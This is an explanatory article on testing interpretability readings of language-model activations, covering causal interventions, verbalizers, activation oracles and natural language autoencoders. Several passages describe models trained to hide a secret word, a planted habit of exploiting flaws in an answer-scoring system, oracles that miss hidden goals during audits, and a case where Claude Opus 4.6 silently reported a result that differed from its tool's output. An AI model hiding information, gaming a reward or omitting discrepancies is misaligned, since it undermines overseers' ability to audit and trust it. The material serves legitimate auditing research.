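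Much of this disagreement is probably about what "encodes" means. The study's codebook puts the word on the top rung, but the checklist Joshi and colleagues offer other researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association. A probing result reported with that word would therefore be two rungs too strong under the codebook but acceptable under the checklist. Excluding gaps that rest only on conventional phrasing lowers the overall figure to 47%. The researchers stress that a gap concerns wording and doesn't make a finding wrong, and one of their worked examples is a strongly worded paper that has been successfully replicated several times. The study is decent evidence that readers can't infer the strength of a result from its verb, but its 53.5% figure is rough.

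### The Dallas test

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes an intervention that distinguishes between these possibilities.

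The researchers began with a replacement model, a more readable network that approximately reproduces Haiku's activations, and traced which of its features led to the answer. One group of features seemed to stand for Texas. The same analysis of a prompt about Oakland produced a group for California. The researchers chose these labels and groupings before measuring the effect of any edit. When they then suppressed the Texas features inside Haiku itself on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

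If Haiku had relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, which doesn't pass through Texas, the edit should have left "Austin" in place or, if it damaged the computation, produced an unrelated word. The two-step reading instead predicts one specific city that isn't in the prompt. Deleting the Texas features would have been a weaker test, because general damage can also make "Austin" disappear.

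The researchers also checked that the edits didn't change what they were supposed to leave alone. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected those that push Haiku towards naming a capital, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

The Dallas case has some weaknesses as a model for other tests. It had no predicted success rate. Some swaps also needed a stronger edit than others, especially those that replaced Texas with something other than a US state. A researcher who can increase the strength until the expected answer appears has an extra way to succeed, so a stricter version would fix the strength in advance. Lindsey and colleagues say that their examples are success cases and that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter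 of the prompts they tried. They also conclude that the memorised shortcut exists alongside the two-step route, so the test supports the claim that the Texas step contributes to the answer, but not that the answer depends only on that step.

Šekrst and Geld treat the case as the best available standard but note that the edited features belong to the replacement model. The check is still partly independent because the answer comes from Haiku. If the replacement model misrepresented Haiku's computation, it would tend to predict effects that don't appear. The change in Haiku's answer is therefore better evidence than the changes in other features, some of which the editing procedure guarantees.

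### Counting flips against a rival

Most interventions don't work every time, so the researcher needs a way to weigh a mixed result. In the invented test of the Russian reading, that reading predicts that the reply will flip to English in 80% of trials, while its rival predicts 30%. The researcher runs 20 trials, each with a different message, and the reply flips in 14.

If a reading gives each trial a probability p of a flip, the probability of a particular sequence with k flips in n trials is pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Dividing the reading's probability by the rival's gives the likelihood ratio:

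(0.8 / 0.3)¹⁴ × (0.2 / 0.7)⁶ ≈ 500

The 14 flips favour the reading over its rival by about 500 to 1. Each flip multiplies the ratio by about 2.7, and each trial without a flip divides it by 3.5. Seven flips would have favoured the rival by about 12,000 to 1, and it takes at least 12 to favour the reading. Someone who started out thinking the rival was ten times as likely as the reading would divide the 500 by 10 and end up favouring the reading by about 50 to 1.

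If the rival also predicted 80%, every trial would multiply the ratio by 1, so running more trials wouldn't help distinguish the two readings. This is the case for the anger probe that really detects capital letters, as long as every angry test message is in capitals. If the rival predicted 70%, the 14 flips would count slightly against the reading. Even if the reading were right, the researcher would need about 240 trials on average to reach 500 to 1, compared with about 12 against the rival that predicts 30%. It is therefore usually better to look for an intervention on which the readings disagree sharply than to run more trials of one on which they almost agree.

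The ratio compares only the two readings in it. Fourteen flips in 20 is 70%, so a third reading that predicts 70% would fit a little better than the one under test, and both might be wrong about why the replies flip. The calculation also assumes independent trials, and 20 paraphrases of a single message may amount to little more than one trial. Finally, the researcher has to make both predictions before seeing the results, because choosing the reading's rate afterward can make the reading look better than it is.

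### Scoring an interpreter's confidence

Pass/fail results can also show how well an interpreter's stated confidence predicts whether its readings pass. The Brier score measures this as the average of (c − o)², where c is the stated confidence and o is 1 for a reading that passes and 0 for one that fails. Lower is better, and an interpreter whose stated confidence is always 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose an interpreter gives each of 50 readings a 90% chance of passing, and 30 pass. Its score is (30 × 0.1² + 20 × 0.9²) / 50 = 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always giving 50%. If it had given each reading 60%, it would have scored (30 × 0.4² + 20 × 0.6²) / 50 = 0.24. It would also have been perfectly calibrated, but its predictions wouldn't help anyone choose which readings to trust. Now suppose it gives 90% to thirty of the readings, of which 27 pass, and 15% to the other twenty,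 of which 3 pass. The same number pass and the interpreter is still calibrated, but its score improves to about 0.11 because it has separated most of the readings that pass from those that fail.

Real verbalizers can do much worse than this invented one. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) studied four activation oracles, which are verbalizers that answer questions about another model's activations. Each target model had learned a secret word that it would hint at but never write, and the oracle had to name the word. Asked for a confidence from 0 to 100, the oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" essentially every time and was right in about 22% of cases, giving a Brier score of about 0.78. The oracle for Qwen3.6-27B was on average more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

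The same oracles can provide better confidence signals than the number they write. Torrielli and colleagues asked each question twenty times with some randomness and used the share of the most common answer as the confidence. They measured how often a random correct answer received a higher confidence than a random wrong one, where 50% is no better than chance. The rate was 40–53% for the written number, 72–89% for agreement among the twenty answers, and at least 92% when the oracle scored each of the twenty possible words directly. Scoring the words also raised the oracle's accuracy from 22–43% to 53–65%.

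The best of these methods needs a list of possible answers, which someone auditing a model for a hidden objective won't have. Also, the secret-word game tests only whether the oracle can recover a word, so a confidence measure that works there may not work for predicting the result of an intervention.

### Confident explanations that failed causal tests

Each GPT-2 XL label came with a score. GPT-4 used the label to simulate when the neuron would fire, and the score was the correlation between that simulation and the neuron's real activity. Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8, then tested those labels on new sentences.

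The neurons fired on 64% of the words and phrases that fitted their labels, and only half of what made them fire fitted the label. Within this top group, labels with higher scores weren't more accurate. One reason is that the score used just ten passages for each neuron, five with its strongest activations and five at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but is labelled "years 2000 and 2001". Five random passages will almost never contain "2001", so the mistaken label can still get a perfect score.

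The causal test used tasks that GPT-2 XL could already do, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron carries the year, replacing its value with the one it takes in "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues ran tests like this on groups of neurons whose labels mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places. On most tasks, editing the neurons with the most confident labels had about as much effect as editing random ones. Editing neurons with number labels had more effect than editing random ones, but still far less than editing neurons picked simply by how closely their firing tracked the relevant words. The larger effect of those neurons shows that the tasks could detect a causal role where there was one.

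GPT-2 XL is a small, old model, and labelling tools have improved since 2023, so the error rates are weak evidence about current labels. They are still a good reason not to accept an interpreter's own score in place of an intervention. Huang and colleagues found no task where editing a single neuron changed the behaviour, probably because the model spreads such concepts over hundreds of neurons. That is evidence against "this neuron carries the year", but it doesn't settle whether GPT-2 XL represents years at all. They add that a positive result on one suitable task is strong evidence for a label, whereas a failed task only lowers confidence, because another task might have worked. Naming the task in advance limits how often a label's defender can explain away a failure this way.

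### Training interpreters on the results of interventions

GPT-4 wrote those labels without seeing the effects of editing a neuron. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained interpreters on the effects of edits. They gave Qwen3-8B, an open language model, prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced part of its internal state with the corresponding part from "Rome is the capital of". They recorded whether the answer changed and what it changed to. The interpreters learned to predict these results from the inserted activation and a description of the edit.

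A copy of Qwen3-8B trained in this way got the whole prediction right on 64.0% of new edits, compared with 54.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, a model from another company given the same training, and 5.0% for Qwen3-8B without the training. The gap was wider when the intervention deleted a hint such as "Hint: A" from a multiple-choice question, with scores of 83.4% for the trained copy, 58.1% for Llama and 8.9% for untrained Qwen. Untrained Qwen predicted a change in its answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had balanced the questions so that the hint affected the answer in about half.

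Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own internals. But a copy of the target model may do better simply because it already works with activations in the same format, whereas Llama has to learn to translate them. In their related experiments on feature labels, interpreters did better the more their activations resembled the target's, and a much larger Llama model didn't beat the small one at describing itself.

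These interpreters are easy to score because their output is already a prediction, but that prediction may not contain a concept. An interpreter can correctly predict that the answer will become "Italy" without stating what the edited activation represents, so its success doesn't validate a reading such as "this state encodes the country". The interpreter also got more than a third of the patching predictions wrong, on simple factual sentences of the kind it had trained on. Li and colleagues recommend checking such explanations with more rigorous methods whenever the stakes are high.

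Training a model to explain itself can also change the behaviour it is supposed to explain. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answers would change if a certain cue were removed, using labels from the model before training. A penalty kept its ordinary behaviour close to the original, but some drift remained. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints in multiple-choice questions, 82% for moral judgements of Reddit posts and 63% for refusals, even though its training labels described the old behaviour.

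Guo and colleagues found a possible reason using activation patching, in which they copied activations between pairs of prompts, one position at a time. Edits that shifted the model's answer tended to shift its explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89. This suggests that the answer and the explanation depend on the same activations, at least in the hint task, the only one they tested this way. Without the penalty, the correlation fell to 0.53, and the explanations described the old model better than the current one. An interpreter like that could score well against stored results and still mislead someone about the model in use, so its readings need testing on the current version.

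## Checking that the reading comes from the model and not from the interpreter

Designing an intervention to test a sentence that the interpreter made up is mostly wasted effort. Verbalizers are more prone than probes to making things up, because they can recover the text the target model was processing and comment on that, or fill gaps from their own knowledge. How well a verbalizer can produce readings this way depends on how it receives the activation and what its training rewarded.

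### How a verbalizer receives an activation

Patchscopes, the simplest method, needs no training when the verbalizer is a copy of the target model. A researcher stores the activation of one token, for example the last token of "Lyon", and gives the verbalizer an unfinished sentence such as "The name of the city is". While the verbalizer processes that sentence, the researcher replaces one of its activations with the stored one and sees how the sentence continues. The usual scoring is generous because researchers repeat the swap at every layer of the verbalizer and count a success if any output contains the right answer.

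Latent interpretation tuning, the method introduced with LatentQA, trains the verbalizer on questions and answers about activations. It gives the verbalizer the activations of every token at one layer, while Patchscopes passes on the activation of a single token.

Activation oracles build on this training. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes an oracle as a lightly retrained copy of the target model with a placeholder token in its prompt. After its second layer, the copy rescales the target's activation h to the length ‖r‖ of its own activation r at the placeholder, then adds it to r, giving r + ‖r‖ · h/‖h‖. The oracle learns by answering questions about a hidden system prompt, making yes/no classifications, and predicting the tokens before or after the activation.

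That last exercise rewards an oracle for recovering text. An oracle that is good at this can answer many questions about the target model by working out what the model had read. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, call this "text inversion" and give it as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate. They also report hallucinations and vagueness. Their improved training made oracles more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

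### The natural language autoencoder

A natural language autoencoder consists of a verbalizer and a reconstructor, both modified copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt containing a special token, and the activation h replaces that token's embedding. The verbalizer writes an explanation made up of four or five short passages. The reconstructor keeps only the target's layers up to the one that h came from. It receives the explanation inside another fixed prompt, and a learned transformation turns its activation at the last token into ĥ, an estimate of h.

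Training tries to make the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² small, after scaling every activation to length 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean activation. Suppose guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.5, and the reconstructor's average error is 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the mean scores 0. The NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

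This training can't start from plain copies of the target model, because they write nonsense when given a deep-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained the verbalizer and the reconstructor on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They cut off texts at random points and asked Claude what a language model would be "thinking about" at the cut. The verbalizer learned to produce Claude's summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This alone brought the FVE to about 0.3–0.4. Claude never saw an activation, so its summaries were guesses based on the text.

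The next stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, the reconstructor predicts the activation from each one, and training makes the explanations with smaller errors more likely. The reconstructor trains at the same time on those explanations, with the true activations as targets. A penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, keeps the verbalizer's word choices close to what they were after the warm start.

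The reconstruction error contains no term for readability or truth. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became gibberish while the FVE rose. Claude's summaries and the penalty keep the explanations in fluent English, so fluency is not evidence that an explanation is right.

### Answers available from the text alone

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* compared verbalizers with a baseline that never received an activation. Each task asked for a fact about something named in the input, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The baseline was the same language model with the input text and the question in its prompt. The experiment used two models with about 8 billion parameters each, and these are the average accuracies over six tasks:

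| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Latent interpretation tuning | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The tuned Llama verbalizer beat the baseline on two tasks, naming an athlete's sport (0.84 against 0.76) and position (0.66 against 0.59). On average across tasks, though, access to the activations did not improve performance.

The verbalizers must have used the activations to some extent, since they had no other way to know which country or athlete the question was about. To see how much information they needed, the researchers trained another model to recover the input text from the activations of all its tokens. They then gave the recovered text, errors included, to an ordinary Llama, which did at least as well as the tuned verbalizer on four of the six tasks and worse on the two about athletes. Most of the verbalizer's success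 on these tasks therefore requires only enough information to work out the input, which an auditor with the transcript already has.

### Facts that only one of the two models knows

A better test asks about something that the target model knows and the verbalizer doesn't. The same researchers built a dataset called PersonaQA, which describes people who don't exist and gives each a country, a favourite food, a favourite sport and three other attributes. They trained target models on biographies and interviews of these people and confirmed that the facts had sunk in. Then they asked verbalizers about the people, using the targets' activations. The accuracies for country were:

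| Facts the target model learned | Tuned verbalizer | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that suit the names | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| The same countries, shuffled among the people | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Invented people with invented attributes | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first row alone doesn't show that the verbalizer could read the target's memory, because any language model can guess Japan from a name such as Kenji Tanaka. If the target had learned that this person came from Brazil, a verbalizer that read the target's memory would answer Brazil. When the target had learned shuffled biographies, the verbalizers' answers matched the original biographies more often than the shuffled ones.

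The 0.00 in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the verbalizer would have had to produce a country name it had never encountered. The shuffled version doesn't have this problem, since all its answers are real countries.

The researchers also reversed the mismatch by training a verbalizer on facts about invented people and applying it to an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on those facts. A faithful verbalizer should have failed completely. Instead, the tuned verbalizer got between 12% and 45% right, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes got between 24% and 50%. With at most ten possible answers per attribute, random guessing could explain the lowest of these figures but not the highest. The tuned verbalizer averaged 24% over the six attributes when the target had been trained on the facts and 27% when it had not, so training the target on them made no visible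 difference to how often the verbalizer reported them.

A linear probe on the activations of a target that had learned the facts got only 18% to 38% right. This suggests that the facts were hard to find there, which would partly explain the verbalizers' errors. A model can learn a fact without representing it in the activations under study. In that case, the verbalizers should have reported that the activation doesn't show the answer, but they gave one anyway. These results all come from short factual questions and fairly small models, and none involve NLAs.

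### Oracles with blind spots

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) reports that training a verbalizer on its target's activations can worsen failures caused by differences between the two models' knowledge, even though it seems an obvious remedy. Bersia and Gaintseva trained copies of Qwen3-8B to play the secret-word game, each hiding one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and then trained oracles on the activations of different copies.

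An oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B, which had no secret word, named the hidden word in 94% of tests. Accuracy was 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret word, and only 35% for those trained on a copy with the same word they had to find. The gap was smaller when the target copies had learned to refuse outright when asked for their word, and all the oracles were less accurate on those copies.

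The blind spot was in the oracle. On a model with two hidden words, "leaf" and "moon", the leaf oracle gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and the moon oracle did the reverse. A probe could still recover the missing word from the failing oracle's activations, well above chance. When Bersia and Gaintseva undid the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 only, the word became much more likely to appear in its answers. The information had reached the oracle, but training had kept it out of the answers. A plausible cause is that the word was present in every training example, so it never helped the oracle tell one answer from another, but Bersia and Gaintseva haven't worked out the mechanism.

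The experiment covered only five words in one family of models, so nobody knows how common such blind spots are. But someone auditing a model for a hidden goal might well train an oracle on that model, ask about the goal and take a blank answer as reassurance, even though blank answers in this experiment were most likely exactly where the secret was.

### False claims in NLA explanations

NLAs can't infer their explanations from a question, but they still make many false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran theirs on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract and judge each checkable claim about the text. For the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA, the text supported 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of claims about people, places and other named things, and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. The false claims were usually close to the text's actual content. For example, the explanation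 of a passage about Korean historical records named a real chronicle that the passage never mentions.

They suggest reading explanations for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur. When they compared the explanations for the last ten tokens of a text, claims that appeared at several positions were more likely to be true. But recurrence is only partly independent confirmation, because neighbouring activations share much of their content and the same verbalizer reads them all. A guess like the Kenji Tanaka one would probably recur too.

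Another check uses the reconstructor. If a claim reflects something in the activation, deleting it from the explanation should make the reconstruction worse. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false ones. The results for single texts were so noisy that the researchers call the reconstructor a weak verifier of individual claims.

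The rate of false claims in the Claude NLAs stayed about level during training, despite this pressure against them. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained NLAs for three open models and found that the rate rose as reconstruction improved. In the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, between 76% and 93% of claims had no support in the text or contradicted it. One source text gave a singer's stage name and real name, but the explanation gave several other names, which also disagreed with each other.

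The same explanations were informative enough that a language model that saw only the explanation could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The figures for false claims may also be too high, because the judge compared each claim with the source text. If an explanation correctly reported something the model had inferred but the text didn't state, the claim would count as unsupported, even though people want that kind of report from an NLA.

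Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward. If an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, an explanation that truthfully rules out up and down leaves two opposites, whose average is zero. The reconstructor's best single guess is then no better than before, so the verbalizer gets no reward for the information. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and trains it to remove the noise. Ruling out candidates then helps, and false claims increased less during training. But Flow-NLA still rewards predicting activations, and they acknowledge that it may still favour unsupported wording.

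A more direct remedy is to train the interpreter with a language-model judge that rewards verifiably true claims and penalises verifiably false ones. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested this in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. Using the judge for fifty steps at the end of training substantially improved accuracy, but using it throughout training made the explanations vague and full of hedges. The judge can check only claims about the text, so the improvement may not carry over to claims about the model's reasoning.

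### An NLA trained on false statements

An experiment in August 2026 tested how many true claims an explanation needs for a good reconstruction, if most of its claims can be false. The researchers used Anthropic's released code on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only the summaries that Claude wrote for the warm start.

They first tried a harmless corruption, appending the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. After the warm start, the verbalizer repeated it. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps, presumably because explanations have a length limit and a sentence that never varies gives the reconstructor no information.

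The researchers then asked Claude for summaries that were related to the text but false. After the warm start, the NLA trained on these had an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for one trained on normal summaries. Reinforcement learning raised the scores to 0.68 and 0.70. To check whether it had also made the first NLA's explanations more truthful, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the claims in its explanations of 1,000 new texts. Claude rated 99.3% of the claims implausible, meaning untrue of the text. The normal NLA's share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

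The researchers give two possible explanations. The first is that a small amount of accurate information has a large effect. Even when told to make everything up, Claude nearly always quoted the text's last word correctly, and that word strongly affects the activation. For a text about exercise machines that broke off mid-word, both NLAs reported the fragment "exer" but got most of the rest wrong. Another NLA, trained only on the last paragraph of each normal summary, which describes the final token, still reached 0.67.

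The second explanation is that the false statements follow a pattern. If Claude tends to invent one sort of falsehood for recipes and another for legal notices, the reconstructor can learn this pattern and use the falsehoods to reconstruct the text. The result with the last paragraph supports the first explanation, but both could be true.

The experiment used one small, rather old model and 20,000 training documents, compared with 100,000 in Anthropic's set-up. Even the normal NLA's claims were true far less often than those of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to larger models. The Opus NLA strengthens the main point in one respect, because it reconstructs less well (0.61) than either NLA in this experiment but makes more true claims. Denamganaï cites the experiment as evidence that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee believable claims.

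### Identifying a state and describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that this is to be expected, because an explanation can identify an activation well enough to reconstruct it without describing what the activation does. In their example, an explanation describes a state as firing on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. Those words may be enough to reconstruct the activation. Deleting the claim about softening bad news, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as much as the new wording changed the reconstructed activation. A researcher could distinguish the two claims by suppressing the state, since only the claim about softening bad news predicts blunter replies.

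Denamganaï also proves that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that readers will learn the right thing from an NLA's explanations. Suppose someone swaps "angry" and "calm" in every explanation and has the reconstructor swap them back before using the text. Every score stays the same, but a reader now gets the wrong emotion each time. The warm start and the penalty make such a swap unlikely in practice, but the score doesn't measure whether they worked.

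The evidence from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues only partly answers this. Their deletion experiment shows that the reconstructor depends more on true claims than on false ones. But every claim they deleted was about the input text, so none described what a state does. Šekrst and Geld add that the reconstructor also depended more on related falsehoods than on unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness, and rewards truth only because true claims tend to be close.

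The NLA researchers could also change the model's behaviour by editing an explanation and steering with the difference. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words then refer to a state that affects the output. They point out that the evidence for this comes from the model's behaviour rather than from the reconstruction score, which would have been just as high for a wrong description of the same state.

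A case with a rigged calculator is harder to fit into Šekrst and Geld's argument. Researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 work out a sum with a code tool they had set to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA explanations indicated that it had already computed 491 and was going back to that figure. Attribution graphs, which trace the influence of internal features on an output, confirmed this. Here the explanations correctly described a process. Šekrst and Geld don't deny that this happens. They claim that the score gives no reason to expect it, and a few published successes can't show how often it happens.

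For each of about 95 conversations, Denamganaï had a language model write a short true account and several rivals that changed one or two facts. Another model, the judge, ranked the accounts using only the NLA's explanation. Its gain was the share of the gap between its score with mismatched explanations and a perfect score that it closed when given the right ones. For example, a judge that scores 50 out of 100 with mismatched explanations and 56 with the right ones has gained 12%. When judges had to match an account to its conversation, the gains for Qwen2.5-7B were 58–74%. When the judge had to pick the true account over its close rivals, the gain fell to 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and to about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. The same judge gained 92–100% when given the transcript, and 19% when given an activation oracle's answer instead of the explanation.

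Šekrst and Geld's argument predicts this pattern, although these accounts were about the conversation, not the model's reasoning. In a further test that did concern the reasoning, Denamganaï put a hint in the prompt of a multiple-choice question and asked whether it had caused the model's answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them could learn little about whether it had caused the answer.

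### Running the checks

Suppose a verbalizer reports that a user's first language is Russian. The simplest check is to give another language model the user's message, without any activation, and ask for the writer's first language. If it also answers Russian, the verbalizer may only have inferred the language from the message's text. The result depends on which model is used for the check. Bazzani and Mossing ran almost this test on English essays by writers with nine different first languages. Qwen3-8B identified the language more accurately from NLA explanations of its own activations than from the essay itself, under nearly all of 32 wordings of the question. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the essay alone. The NLA explanations therefore revealed something that Qwen could not report, but an auditor with access to Opus could have identified the language without them.

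When a reading claims to explain why the model did something, the text-only baseline should be tested on predicting behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gives a language model a transcript and a claim about how the target would respond to an altered prompt, and asks for the probability that the claim is true. Some of the predictors can also use an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder. Bazzani and Mossing report that several of these tools, including NLAs, did not improve predictions over the transcript alone. They suggest that activations may hold little information about how the target would respond. Denamganaï's probe suggests otherwise for the hint, where the information was present in the activations but did not appear in the text.

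If researchers plant knowledge in the target model, they know what a correct reading should contain. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's activations from those of a model trained to hide a secret word, and gave the NLA only the difference. It recovered the word for most of the models. Without the subtraction, a verbalizer might guess the word from hints in the conversation, so this kind of test also needs the text-only baseline. Bersia and Gaintseva guarded against such guessing by also testing their models on neutral text and unrelated requests.

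Fraser-Taliente and colleagues planted a more elaborate behavior, a hidden habit of exploiting known flaws in the system that scores a model's answers. Auditing agents with an NLA discovered the underlying cause without access to the training data. However, the NLA began as a copy of the altered model, so its own weights already held the planted knowledge. The PersonaQA results make it a serious worry that the NLA drew on that knowledge instead of reading the activation. But NLAs trained on a later layer of the same model would have started with the same knowledge, and they mentioned individual habits without the underlying cause. The activation must therefore have made some difference to what the verbalizer wrote.

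Separating the two sources requires a target and a verbalizer that have learned different things. A researcher could train a copy of the target to associate vodka with Spanish speakers, leave the verbalizer unchanged, and use a message that mentions vodka. If the verbalizer still reports Russian, the association comes from the verbalizer. The reverse test uses a verbalizer that has learned something the target hasn't. Above-chance accuracy on that information is then evidence that the verbalizer isn't reading its answers from the target.

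Paraphrasing tests whether an NLA's verbalizer and reconstructor have developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded the explanations, shuffled their passages and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly each time. Condensing the explanations to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but it also removed information. Denamganaï instead replaced the reconstructor with one from another NLA family that had never trained with the verbalizer. This made no significant difference for Qwen, but Gemma's own reconstructor performed better than the replacement, which suggests some private code.

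An explanation can pass all of these rewording tests and still be false, because a faithful paraphrase of a false claim is also false. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim separately, reversing one at a time to see whether the reconstruction gets worse. Šekrst and Geld propose a similar rule for claims about what a state does. If editing a claim leaves the reconstruction unchanged, the score doesn't support the claim, and it should be labelled "unverified". If the reconstruction changes, researchers can use the difference as a steering direction and test the claim on the model's behaviour.

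## Choosing and carrying out the intervention

An auditor has five main ways to test on the model itself whether a state encodes that the user's first language is Russian. They can delete part of the activation, replace it with the activation from another message, replace only one direction within it, push it along a direction, or rewrite the message instead of editing the activation. Any of these might turn a Russian reply into an English one, but they support different conclusions, and each can produce the predicted reply even when the interpreter's reading is wrong.

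### Ablation

Ablating a component means removing its contribution to see how the output changes. Zero ablation sets its activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with its value from a randomly chosen input. If the output changes, the component affects the output on the tested prompts, though general damage to the model could also cause the change.

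Setting an activation to zero isn't necessarily a neutral act. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied neurons that help a model judge whether a statement is true, using pairs of statements that differ in one attribute. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. The midpoint, m = 2, favours neither answer. They describe any replacement value v as a dose:

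λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here Δ is the neuron's value on the other statement minus its value on this one, so for the true statement Δ = 1 − 3 = −2. Leaving the neuron unchanged gives a dose of 1, setting it to the midpoint gives 0, and setting it to its value on the false statement gives −1. Setting it to zero gives 2(2 − 0)/(−2) = −2, so a researcher who meant to remove the neuron's information has instead pushed it well past its value on the false statement. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose varies from pair to pair and can be large when the two values are close together.

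An ablation that changes nothing is poor evidence that a component has no role, because the rest of the network can compensate. Researchers call this self-repair. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, can complete sentences such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave a coin to" with the name that appears only once. To do this, it relies on attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. When researchers ablate the heads that copy the name, other heads partly take over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested whether ablating heads one at a time could identify eight known backups among 141 heads. A random backup ranked above a random other head only 60% of the time, where 50% is chance. Ranking the heads by how much their effect grew after the main heads were removed raised this to 94%.

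Ahmad and colleagues argue that some components oppose the main signal all the time, and that ablation removes what they were opposing rather than switching on backups. They tested four open models, in each of which one or two neurons carried more than half of the true/false verdict. The contributions of 68 of the 81 downstream components they examined changed roughly linearly with the dose, and 52 of those moved against the main neurons. An emergency backup would instead stay inactive until the signal was gone, then become active abruptly. The evidence comes from a single task with a one-word answer, and the researchers chose the components for their links to words about truth, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

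Another experiment supports only part of this account. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads, one by one, from Pythia-410M, a small open model. Backup heads contributed more and more, while heads that normally suppress copied words almost stopped doing so. Cutting only the direct connection from those ten heads also weakened the suppression, as the account would predict, but the backup heads barely changed. Something other than the loss of direct input must therefore have made the backup heads contribute more when the ten heads were removed.

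### Swapping activations and causal abstraction

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, copies an activation from the model's run on one input (the source) into its run on another (the base). Unlike zero ablation, it inserts values that the model produces, and we can use the interpreter's reading to predict a specific new output.

Researchers use these swaps to test whether a simple program describes what a network does. They match each variable in the program to a part of the network. The program is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the program always gives the same output as making the matching change in the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tested swaps for which the two outputs agree.

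Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and the hypothesis is that it first computes S = a + b, stores S in a particular activation, and then adds c. To test this, we copy that activation from a run on the source input (4, 5, 6) into a run on the base input (1, 2, 3). The network should then output 9 + 3 = 12 if the hypothesis is right, but 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 if the activation holds only a.

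| Base | Source | Program's prediction | Output if the activation holds only a |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 9 |
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 2, 0) | 9 | 9 |
| (2, 2, 1) | (3, 1, 5) | 5 | 6 |
| (0, 5, 2) | (5, 0, 1) | 7 | 12 |

If the last column shows what the network does, the program is right for one swap in four, an accuracy of 25%. But a researcher who tested only pairs with the same b, as in the second row, would measure 100% and accept the wrong program.

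A perfect score can also be uninformative because the program is trivial. Copying the whole activation from the source run at the end of a network makes the network give the source's answer. This perfectly matches the program "output the source's answer", which doesn't explain how the network computed that answer.

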